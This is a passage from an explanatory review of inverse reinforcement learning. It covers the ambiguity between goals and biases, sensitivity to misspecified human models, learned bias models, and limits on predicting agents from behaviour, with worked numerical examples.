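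They call these pairs *degenerate*. Depending on the pair, the friend wants nothing, wants to do exactly what they do, or wants to do anything else and always fails.

The shortest program for the simplest compatible pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, which is the result of applying the planner to the reward function. A second short addition turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input. If the additions total at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A similar argument covers opposite goals, because two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats every reward as its negative. The complexities of these two pairs therefore also differ by at most c.

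These proofs assume a programming language that can express the additions briefly. Complexity depends on the language, so one could invent a language that encodes the true pair as a single zero and requires a very long program for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, but they have no exact standard for "small". The NeurIPS reviewer who mentioned Everitt's theorem asked for an upper bound on the corresponding constant in the submitted version.

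The size of c matters because, if each extra bit of complexity halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits makes one pair about a million times as probable as the other. Two pairs can therefore have "comparable complexity" in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense and still have very different priors. Their proofs show that favouring simpler pairs does not guarantee finding the true one. To conclude that it would lead an observer to a degenerate pair, they also need the claim that the true pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one.

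| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| Any policy an assistant follows has at least half the maximum regret under some compatible reward function | Proved |
| Degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for languages in which the additions are short |
| (p, R) and (−p, −R) are within c bits of each other | Proved for the same languages |
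| The true pair is not close to the simplest | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

### The case for the conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "true" if people would consider it a reasonable account of someone's goals and biases. They argue that such an account must contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner for these people would have to specify how strong this *anchoring* effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would determine how far the person falls short of their goals in every situation. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, in which the person either never falls short or always falls short by the same amount.

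They also argue that this detail is not already in the behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. People also disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle in decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's biases would therefore partly reflect the background of whoever wrote it.

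However, high complexity alone does not establish the conjecture, because human behaviour is complicated and the shortest program that produces it may be long. If that program worked by simulating the person's real goals and biases, the true pair would be among the simplest. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that no short procedure can extract the biases from the behaviour. Their evidence is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for one without success, which they describe as indicative but not a proof.

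The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about the strength of this case. One praised the paper's quality and originality. Another objected that it made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people, and that existing methods work well enough in practice even though they do not guarantee the true reward. The second objection is fair for tasks in which a machine only has to copy a skilled person, because any compatible pair is enough. The reviewer who had asked about the constant initially considered the complexity assumption unjustified, but was convinced by Armstrong and Mindermann's reply and raised the paper's score.

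Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs. The indifferent planner still counts as simple under these measures, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet this requirement.

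*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) answers a different objection, raised by a reader called Veedrac. Veedrac suggested that simplicity might separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones, even if it may not be able to separate (p, R) from (−p, −R) as mathematical objects. Armstrong replied that having a preference is an interpretation that an observer chooses, not a fact about the world. Armstrong compares this with Dennett's intentional stance, which also divides a thing into goals and rationality. Dennett does so to predict the thing's behaviour, so a poor choice leads to poor predictions, but an observer who wants to know which goals to serve has no such check.

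This answer will satisfy only those who share Armstrong's view of preferences. Someone who thinks wanting coffee is a state of the brain can accept the theorems and conclude that the observer should look at brains as well as behaviour.

### Why more environments do not help

Inverse reinforcement learning had well-known ambiguities before this one. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer watches an actor with a known planner in enough different environments, as Cao and colleagues proved.

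A new environment cannot separate R from −R when the planner is also unknown. Suppose roadworks block the street, and walking on from the near café now leads home. Under R, going in is worth 0.2 and walking on is worth −0.1, so the rational friend goes in. Under −R, the totals are −0.2 and 0.1, and the anti-rational friend picks the lower one, so he goes in as well. The two match in every environment, because choosing the lowest total of −R always means choosing the highest total of R. The indifferent planner can match them too, if its list is extended to cover each environment.

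Telling the friend that the near café was open did separate a preference from a false belief, because both hypotheses included the assumption that the friend usually acts sensibly on their beliefs. Without that assumption, a visit to the near café could just as well come from someone who hates the place.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer can infer preferences, but only with *normative assumptions*, which favour one pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Behaviour cannot confirm such an assumption. In his post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong notes that adding one is equivalent to changing the prior.

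One candidate assumption is that expressed regret accurately reflects what a person wanted. In Armstrong's example, someone randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. To an observer with no assumptions, these remarks are only more actions, and the person may have wanted either present. If expressed regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword.

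Even then, the person might be anti-rational. They might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at lying every time. More behaviour can now help. Suppose the person can influence which present arrives and keeps trying to get the sword. They must be rational about obtaining presents, so the remaining alternative is a planner that is rational about presents and anti-rational about speech. This planner needs a longer description than one that is rational about both, so a preference for simplicity can now count against it.

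Under the same assumption, we would infer that the smoker in Evans and colleagues' example, who regrets each cigarette, wants to quit. But regret isn't always sincere. A person may praise a present because the relative who gave it is in the room, and one reader of Armstrong's post imagined someone who regrets every choice they make. Armstrong accepts that the assumption works only in some contexts and that those contexts are complicated to describe. He suggests asking people when their own or others' regret is likely to be genuine, which requires also assuming that they answer correctly.

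Evidence about the actor's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident betting that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations. An observer who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the observer would still need assumptions about what each part of the procedure represents.

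People seem able to tell goals from biases. Nearly everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a love of high numbers, and the people who watched the gem puzzle agreed about which gem the actor wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about each other's goals must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Agreement alone does not make these priors correct. But since Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable pair by human judgement, the shared priors are an obvious place for a designer to look for the missing assumptions.

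### Restricting the planners

Most designers break the tie by allowing only a few planners. The 2017 version of the paper discusses Evans and colleagues' model of the walks to lunch, which allows six planners. Armstrong and Mindermann are not surprised that the model infers preferences well, since none of its planners is anti-rational. They do not mean this as a criticism, because any successful method has to make some assumptions.

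Softmax choice contains a similar restriction. Changing the sign of both β and the values leaves the probability of a single choice unchanged. A friend with β = 2.2 who likes the far café behaves like a friend with β = −2.2 who dislikes it. Designers exclude the second friend by requiring β to be at least zero, which is a normative assumption even if it seems too obvious to defend.

In the 2016 discussion, Christiano argued that in value inference a designer normally builds one model in which a person's values are among the hidden causes of their behaviour, and the observer infers them like any other hidden cause. Armstrong preferred to separate a model that predicts behaviour from one that interprets it. If someone at gunpoint reports being perfectly happy, a sensible interpretation is that they are lying, but a model of them as perfectly rational implies that they like being threatened.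 Christiano found the separation odd, but agreed that a single model of the right kind would be very hard to build and was sceptical that anyone could do it.

The models of walkers, players and drivers are all of Christiano's kind, and they can infer definite goals because their designers decided which faults were possible. Christiano expects this to work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company. Greater accuracy would not solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. A machine meant to do better than the person needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard. If the list of permitted faults leaves out the real one, the observer can confidently infer the wrong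 goal.

### What behaviour says about choices in new settings

Armstrong and Mindermann gave the observer the whole policy and asked about goals. A real observer sees the actor in only some settings and often wants only to predict what they will do in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this problem for AI systems. They assumed that the system always takes the action it expects to be best, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where it is observed, and that the observer can measure the utility it obtains. The only unknown is the system's *world model*, the set of causes and effects it would use to reason about a new setting.

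In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of patients have a particular blood pressure. For them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then has to treat people taking a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The data contain no information about how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond to either treatment at that level. Treatment 1 could therefore work for anything from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent.

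The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could then be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the original data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent; in the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. An observer who knows the AI's goal still cannot predict what it will prescribe without knowing which model it has learned, even though the AI makes no mistakes.

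Behaviour narrows the range, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1, sometimes enough to rule out an action. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 90 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 55 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action in this way, and *strongly predictable* if only one action remains. They prove exactly when each kind of predictability is possible for changes that fix a variable at a known value.

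Unlike in the problem of opposite goals, observing the system in more environments can help here, because experiments on some of the relevant variables tighten the bounds. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its earlier behaviour rules out nothing. An observer also can never establish some beliefs from behaviour, such as whether the system believes its decision was fair in the sense that it would have been equally good had the same patient belonged to a different group.

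Weaker assumptions loosen the bounds. In Bellot and colleagues' calculation, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's predictions in the original setting can be slightly wrong. They also consider an AI that pursues its own measure of health instead of the observer's. If at least 90 per cent of patients who are healthy by the observer's measure are also healthy by the AI's, the limit is −0.64. With no known connection between the two measures, it falls to −1, the same as without any data.

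## What happens when the model of the person is slightly wrong

A designer who allows only a few planners can infer definite goals, but no planner simple enough to write down will match a real person exactly. *Misspecification* means that the observer's model does not include the true process behind the behaviour. Some misspecification is unavoidable, so a designer needs to know how badly a small error in the planner can distort the inferred goal. Some results show that even a tiny error can ruin the inference, while others show that under certain conditions the damage stays in proportion to the error. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in which reward functions the observer considers.

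### More data, same mistake

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways an observer can misjudge an actor. The observer can be wrong about which movements are choices. For example, a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked may reveal nothing about their values. The observer can also be wrong about what the actor knows. A false belief can hide a preference, as in the café example, and someone who knows more than the observer thinks may seem to be making a mistake while following the best available plan. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting a password may appear to enjoy resetting it.

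In one example, a woman has nine days to write a paper. Writing it has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing it brings a reward R, which shrinks slightly with each day of delay. She procrastinates and writes it on the last possible day. A rational actor would write it immediately or not at all.

In a simplified version, a softmax observer treats each day of delay as evidence that R is low. Suppose R is either 2, so that writing is worth 1 overall, or 0.5, so that it is worth −0.5. The observer considers these equally likely and assumes β = 2. If R is 2, she loses almost nothing by waiting on an early day, because she could write tomorrow, so the observer gives waiting a probability of 0.5. If R is 0.5, that probability is 0.73. Each day of waiting multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by 1.46. The odds reach about 10 to 1 after six days and 21 to 1 after eight.

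If R is really 2, the extra days make the observer more confident but no more accurate, because it misreads each one the same way. The person waits because she always plans to start tomorrow, and the model doesn't include that possibility.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller inference about a woman who puts off writing a paper, in which the observer also had to estimate the noise in her choices. After six days, an observer using the rational-choice model was very confident that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally wrote it, the estimate of R, how much she valued the paper, returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. An observer whose model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

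Long-term plans are also easy to misread. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model that infers that the person loves boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a small flaw in its account of the plan can make it fit the behaviour worse overall than the first model.

For example, suppose the false explanation gives each boring day a probability of 0.99 and the last day 0.01, while the true one gives them 0.93 and 0.99. The whole record is then about five times as probable under the false explanation. A second goal pursued in the same way would raise this to 24 times, and a third to about 120. A shortcut to the goal would expose the error, because the false explanation predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on predictions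 closely tied to the goal, even if they make up a small part of the data.

### Which errors an observer can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors three common planners can tolerate. Suppose the observer assumes planner f while the actor uses planner g. With unlimited data, the observer learns the actor's policy, g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. It then looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under f. Skalse and Abate call f *robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

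- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so whatever reward function the observer settles on is equivalent to the true one.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the observer would also succeed if f were correct.
- The planner f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- The planners f and g are different.

They use two standards of equivalence. Two reward functions meet the looser standard if the same policies are best under both, and the stricter one if both rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when an assistant cannot achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others.

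| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; it can fail even when the planner is correct |
| Softmax | Any, as long as the actor takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

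The optimal planner model is so fragile because it assumes every action the actor takes is a best action. If the friend in the café example goes to the wrong café once in a hundred trips, an observer who uses this model has to conclude that both cafés are equally good.

A softmax observer does much better. Suppose the far café is worth 10 to the friend, the near one 9 and going home 0. The friend chooses the far café 80 per cent of the time and each of the other options 10 per cent of the time, which doesn't match a softmax actor with these values. The observer still correctly infers that the far café is best, because the friend goes there most often. But it wrongly infers that the near café is no better than going home, which matters if the far café is full.

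A *maximum causal entropy* actor gets a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its choices random, so it prefers places that offer many options. With α = 1, a street with ten cafés worth 1 each has a value of 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3, while a street with a single café worth 2 has a value of 2. The actor picks the first street 79 per cent of the time, although the best café is on the second. A softmax observer would therefore wrongly expect the actor to prefer the second street.

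A wrong β or α does not change the ranking because it only scales the inferred rewards up or down. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a summary for general readers, Skalse and Abate note that their analysis applies to unlimited data and assumes that large samples behave similarly.

### A discount rate that is off by a hundredth

None of the three planners tolerates any error in the discount rate or in the *transition model*, which gives the probability that each action leads to each next situation. The 2022 paper proved this under a standard that requires the ranking to match exactly, so a slight difference counts as the same failure as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement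 Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this is not guaranteed.

The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate differs at all from the person's true one, the observer cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next and for any planner that discounts exponentially.

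The proof works like the gym example, where a change in one reward cancelled a change in a later one. Suppose someone can go straight home or stop at a bar on the way, and the bar has one effect that evening and another the next morning.

| | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, that evening | 0 | 90 |
| Bar, next morning | 1 | −99 |
| Straight home | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for the bar if each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
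| Total for the bar if it multiplies them by 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

An actor who discounts by 0.90 behaves identically under A and B. An observer who assumes 0.91 sees the actor stop at the bar and concludes that stopping is better at 0.91. This is correct under A, but under B going straight home is better at that rate. A smaller error does not remove the problem, because rewards of 900 and −999 would have the same effect if the observer assumed 0.901.

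A wrong transition model can be just as misleading. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with slippery ground, where an actor who tries to move right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, while another gives -1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. Moves to the left earn the same rewards with the signs reversed. On slippery ground, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both functions. On firm ground, where the actor moves only in straight lines, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who thinks the slippery ground is firm can therefore infer the opposite of what the actor wants.

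Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the predicted behaviour. They proved that no planner whose policies change smoothly with the rewards can guarantee a small distance, however slight the error. Suppose the far café is worth 0.01 more to the friend than the near one. With β = 2.2, the friend goes there on 50.5 per cent of walks, and would go on 49.5 per cent with the opposite preference. An observer whose predictions are off by one percentage point could infer the wrong preference, which counts as the maximum distance of 1. But choosing the wrong café would give the friend only 0.01 less per walk. The result is less worrying than it sounds because the distance ignores the size of the rewards.

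The result about discount rates is harder to dismiss, but it also describes a worst case. It relies on large rewards that almost cancel, which an observer might reasonably consider improbable. Both papers discuss how knowing which rewards are improbable could help. If the true reward function almost certainly belongs to a restricted set, and the observer searches only that set, then only confusions between reward functions in the set matter. For example, if all the reward comes from a single step, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which policy is best. In the bar example, a prior against extreme rewards would favour A, but it would mislead the observer about someone who really does love the evening and suffer for it the next day.

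### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a worst case. They considered tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, they could construct an actor who almost matches the observer's model and for whom every observed action was the most likely one, yet the observer's estimate of that actor's reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

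In their example, an actor chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The observer sees the actor choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the actor greatly overvalues numbers very close to 1. Because this range is so narrow, the actor's overall behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts, and the actor would hardly ever choose a number in it. Hong and colleagues therefore consider such cases unlikely in practice.

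Their positive result rules out these spikes with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This must hold for every action, under both the assumed planner and the true one. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the actor's choices and the model's predictions, a standard measure of difference that is zero when they agree. Suppose the model predicts that the friend will choose the far café 90 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 80 per cent. D is then 0.044. With c = 1, the expected squared error is at most 0.089, which corresponds to an error of about 0.3. If the model predicted 85 per cent instead, the limit would fall to about 0.13.

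The condition mainly excludes actions that become less attractive as a reward grows and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that this seemingly mild condition can fail even in a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that a designer who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a very bad inference without noticing.

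They then tested whether the error stays small under more natural biases. Simulated actors crossed an eight-by-four grid towards a goal worth 3, with lava on the way and a closer stopping place worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some actors underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer assumed neither bias and inferred the value of the goal, within a range from 1 to 4. In all three layouts, small differences between the actual and predicted behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

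The last experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people, trained a network to imitate them, and treated this network as the true planner. They then gradually shifted the observer's model of the player from a near-optimal pilot towards the network. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved. The human players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled flying would tend to place the pad too close to the middle.

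This experiment has an advantage over most studies of human goals, because the researchers placed the pad and so knew the right answer. However, it tested only models between that of a skilled pilot and the correct one. A designer may make other kinds of mistakes, such as attributing the crashes to carelessness when the pilot actually misunderstands gravity.

Hong and colleagues also showed that a wrong discount rate causes a divergence at most proportional to the error in the rate. Skalse and Abate, working under different assumptions, proved that an observer with a slightly wrong rate can't guarantee even a moderately good ranking. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function, and in their experiments the observer already knows every reward in the grid except one, so it cannot confuse a modest goal with a large pleasure followed by a large penalty. Skalse and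 Abate object that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward function fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error as the squared distance between rewards, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

The formula for discount rates also gives a very loose limit. The grid has five possible moves and a maximum reward of 3. If the observer assumes a discount rate of 0.98 and the actor's is 0.97, the formula limits the divergence to 500 and the squared error to 1,000/c. The squared error cannot exceed 4 in this experiment, so the limit is useful only if c is above 250. The reassuring evidence about discount rates therefore comes from the simulations.

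*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a result for actors who are slightly mistaken about what they should be aiming for. If the actor behaves in every environment as though pursuing the same reward function, and that function is close to the true one, then with enough data the inferred reward leads to results in new environments about as good as the actor's own. The result also covers actors whose level of randomness differs from what was assumed, but it does not cover every human fault. A friend who walks to the far café out of habit seems to prefer it on familiar streets but not on unfamiliar ones, so no single reward function close to the true one would explain the friend's behaviour in both places.

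### Learning more from a biased actor

An observer who knows an actor's bias can sometimes learn more from that actor than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in a small grid with two rewards and a hole. The larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller, closer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational actor goes round the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer who thought the two values equally likely still thinks so afterwards. A short-sighted actor, who looks only five steps ahead, goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from the actor's route.

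Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others. The observer tried to infer which of four possible settings described the driver's preferences, such as how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged similarly under all four. More short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise.

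| Steps the driver plans ahead | Published log loss | Typical probability given to the true setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true setting, and the last column converts it back into a probability. With four equally likely settings, an observer who ignored the driving would get 0.25. The observer therefore learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, even with the right model of that driver.

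Random errors can help in a similar way. A perfectly rational actor always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A softmax actor with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 and 95 per cent when it is 3, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behaviour but, given enough observations, can learn it completely from softmax behaviour.

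Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward settings. All but one, a distorted response to gains and losses, had at least one level at which the actor revealed more than a rational actor did. This result does not show that irrational people are generally easier to understand, because it compares only the best level of each bias with rational choice. Many other levels made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

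The advantage also depends on the observer knowing the actor's bias. When the observer treated the same actors as softmax choosers, it often did much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted actor heads for a small reward because the larger one is too far away to be included in its plan. A softmax observer infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The prior gave the true values a reasonable probability, and the observer has now moved most of it to false values.

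An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this damage. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that used a softmax model. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness even helped, as when the observer assumed that an actor discounted the future heavily but the actor planned only a few steps ahead. These actors were all simulated. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not test this.

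A designer can also build an expected fault into the model. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from demonstrations by people who pay more attention to some aspects of it than to others. The model gives each aspect its own reliability parameter instead of using a single β. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup may keep it carefully upright but pay little attention to how close it comes to a laptop. With a single β, the robot could conclude that the person doesn't mind coffee near the laptop. With separate parameters, it can also consider that the person was careless, but the demonstrations may fit both explanations equally well, in which case the robot would have to ask.

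## Learning people's biases with neural networks

A roughly correct model of an actor's bias can prevent much of the damage that a wrong one causes, but a designer may not know which bias to model. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested letting a neural network learn from data how an actor plans. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. An observer that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

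### Two ways to train a planner

Shah and colleagues' network takes a map and a set of rewards, and returns the probability of each action at each place. It is modelled on value iteration, a standard planning method that spreads the value of a reward outwards across the map. If a square is worth 10 and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9, the first pass gives the neighbouring squares 9, and the second gives the squares beyond them 8.1. The network makes ten such passes, but it learns the rule for spreading value from data. It can therefore learn to represent, for example, an actor who misjudges the risk of slipping.

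The network is *differentiable*, which means that one can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted actions. If the rewards are known, the designer can use this to adjust the weights until the predicted actions match the actor's. If the weights are fixed, the designer can adjust the rewards to get the same match.

Learning the planner this way requires behaviour from many environments and the assumption that the actor plans the same way in all of them. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of opposite goals remains, so the observer needs a further assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two.

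In one scheme, the actor's rewards are known for some of the tasks. The observer learns the planner from those tasks, then keeps the planner's weights fixed and infers the rewards in the others. Researchers can sometimes make the rewards known by setting the goal themselves, as Hong and colleagues did when they placed the landing pad in Lunar Lander.

The other scheme does not use known rewards but assumes that the actor is close to rational. The network first learns to copy a simulated rational actor and makes an initial estimate of the rewards. Training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real actor's behaviour.

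### What learning gained and lost

Shah and colleagues tested both schemes on six kinds of simulated actor in 14-by-14 grids. Each grid had seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One actor was rational, two were hyperbolic discounters (one Naive, one Sophisticated), one planned only a few steps ahead, and two were overconfident or underconfident that a move would have its most likely result. Each actor also had a version that made random errors according to the softmax rule.

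They scored each method by having an ideal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward it collected. The table shows the average of their published scores, in per cent, over the six actors of each kind.

| How the observer models the planner | Actors without random error | Actors with random error | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a rational actor | 87 | 47 | 67 |
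| Network trained on a softmax actor | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that learns the planner, assuming near-rationality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation for a near-rational actor | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The networks that learned the planner did better on average than the other networks. For each kind of actor, they did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and a designer would not need to know in advance which assumption was better.

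The last row shows the loss from using a network instead of an exact calculation. For the fully rational actor, the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the network with some known rewards scored 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this only for actors that made no random errors, where the exact calculation beat every network even though it ignored the actors' biases. When actors did make random errors, the exact calculation did about as badly as the network that assumed rationality, so its overall average was well below those of both learning schemes.

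Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning human biases flexibly and relying on what researchers already know about them. They expect better planning networks to reduce the loss. They also note that assuming one planner for many tasks is very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. All their actors were simulated, and each observer had 8,000 demonstrations, far more than a designer could easily collect from one person.

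### Accurate predictions from the wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each method predicted the actor's next action in new grids that had the same rewards but different walls. Several actions are often equally good, so even a correct model would make many mistakes. These are the results for the fully rational actor.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly (%) | True reward collected (%) |
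|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| The same, starting from a rational planner | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0 | 86.9 |
| Exact calculation for a near-rational actor | 25.7 | 98.1 |

Training from scratch predicted actions most accurately, but it inferred almost nothing useful about what the actor wanted and was the worst method for helping the actor. It found a planner and a set of rewards that together reproduced the behaviour, but nothing forced the rewards to describe the actor's goals. It scored the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve actors, which suggests that its inferred rewards hardly depended on the actor. The exact calculation predicted actions only slightly better than random guessing among the five possible moves, yet its rewards were nearly as good as the true ones.

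### Codes for an actor's character

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that predicts an actor's behaviour without a separate planner and reward function. One part of the network condenses the actor's past episodes into a short list of numbers that represents the actor's character. Another part summarises the current episode so far. A third uses both summaries to predict what the actor will do next, which object it will take and where it will go.

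ToMnet learns its prior from the actors it meets in training. In the simplest experiment, actors chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues created several populations, including one whose members nearly always repeated a favourite action and one whose members varied their actions much more. If an actor has taken the same action in all n observations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will do so again as

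(n + α) / (n + 5α)

where α is 0.01 for the repetitive population and 3 for the varied one. After one observation, the probability is 0.96 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. ToMnet came close to the correct answers for each population without having the formula. (With two options and α = 1, this is the rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' hierarchical model used for the blue and red objects.)

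A network trained on one population made worse predictions about actors from another. The designer no longer writes down a prior but still influences it by choosing the training population. For example, a network trained mostly on patient actors would initially predict patient behaviour from a new actor.

Some of the codes were easy to interpret. When actors simply walked to a preferred object, a code of two numbers grouped them by preference. With more complex actors, which were neural networks, two numbers were too few for good predictions, and codes of eight numbers showed no clear pattern. Rabinowitz and colleagues then added a penalty for every bit of information in the code. With the penalty, two of the eight numbers represented the kind of actor (blind, sighted without memory, or sighted with memory), two represented the preferred object, and four went unused. The code also split the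 sighted actors without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

The researchers interpreted the numbers by colouring each actor's point on a graph according to the actor's kind and preferred object, which they knew because they had trained the actors. A designer studying people has no such labels. As the wall-followers show, a designer can sometimes interpret a new group by comparing its predicted behaviour with another group's, but this describes what its members do without explaining why.

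The code also can't contain differences that never affect behaviour. A blind actor can't act on its preference for an object, so that part of its code stayed at the prior. ToMnet also barely distinguished actors who could see an area seven squares wide from those who could see nine, because they behaved so similarly.

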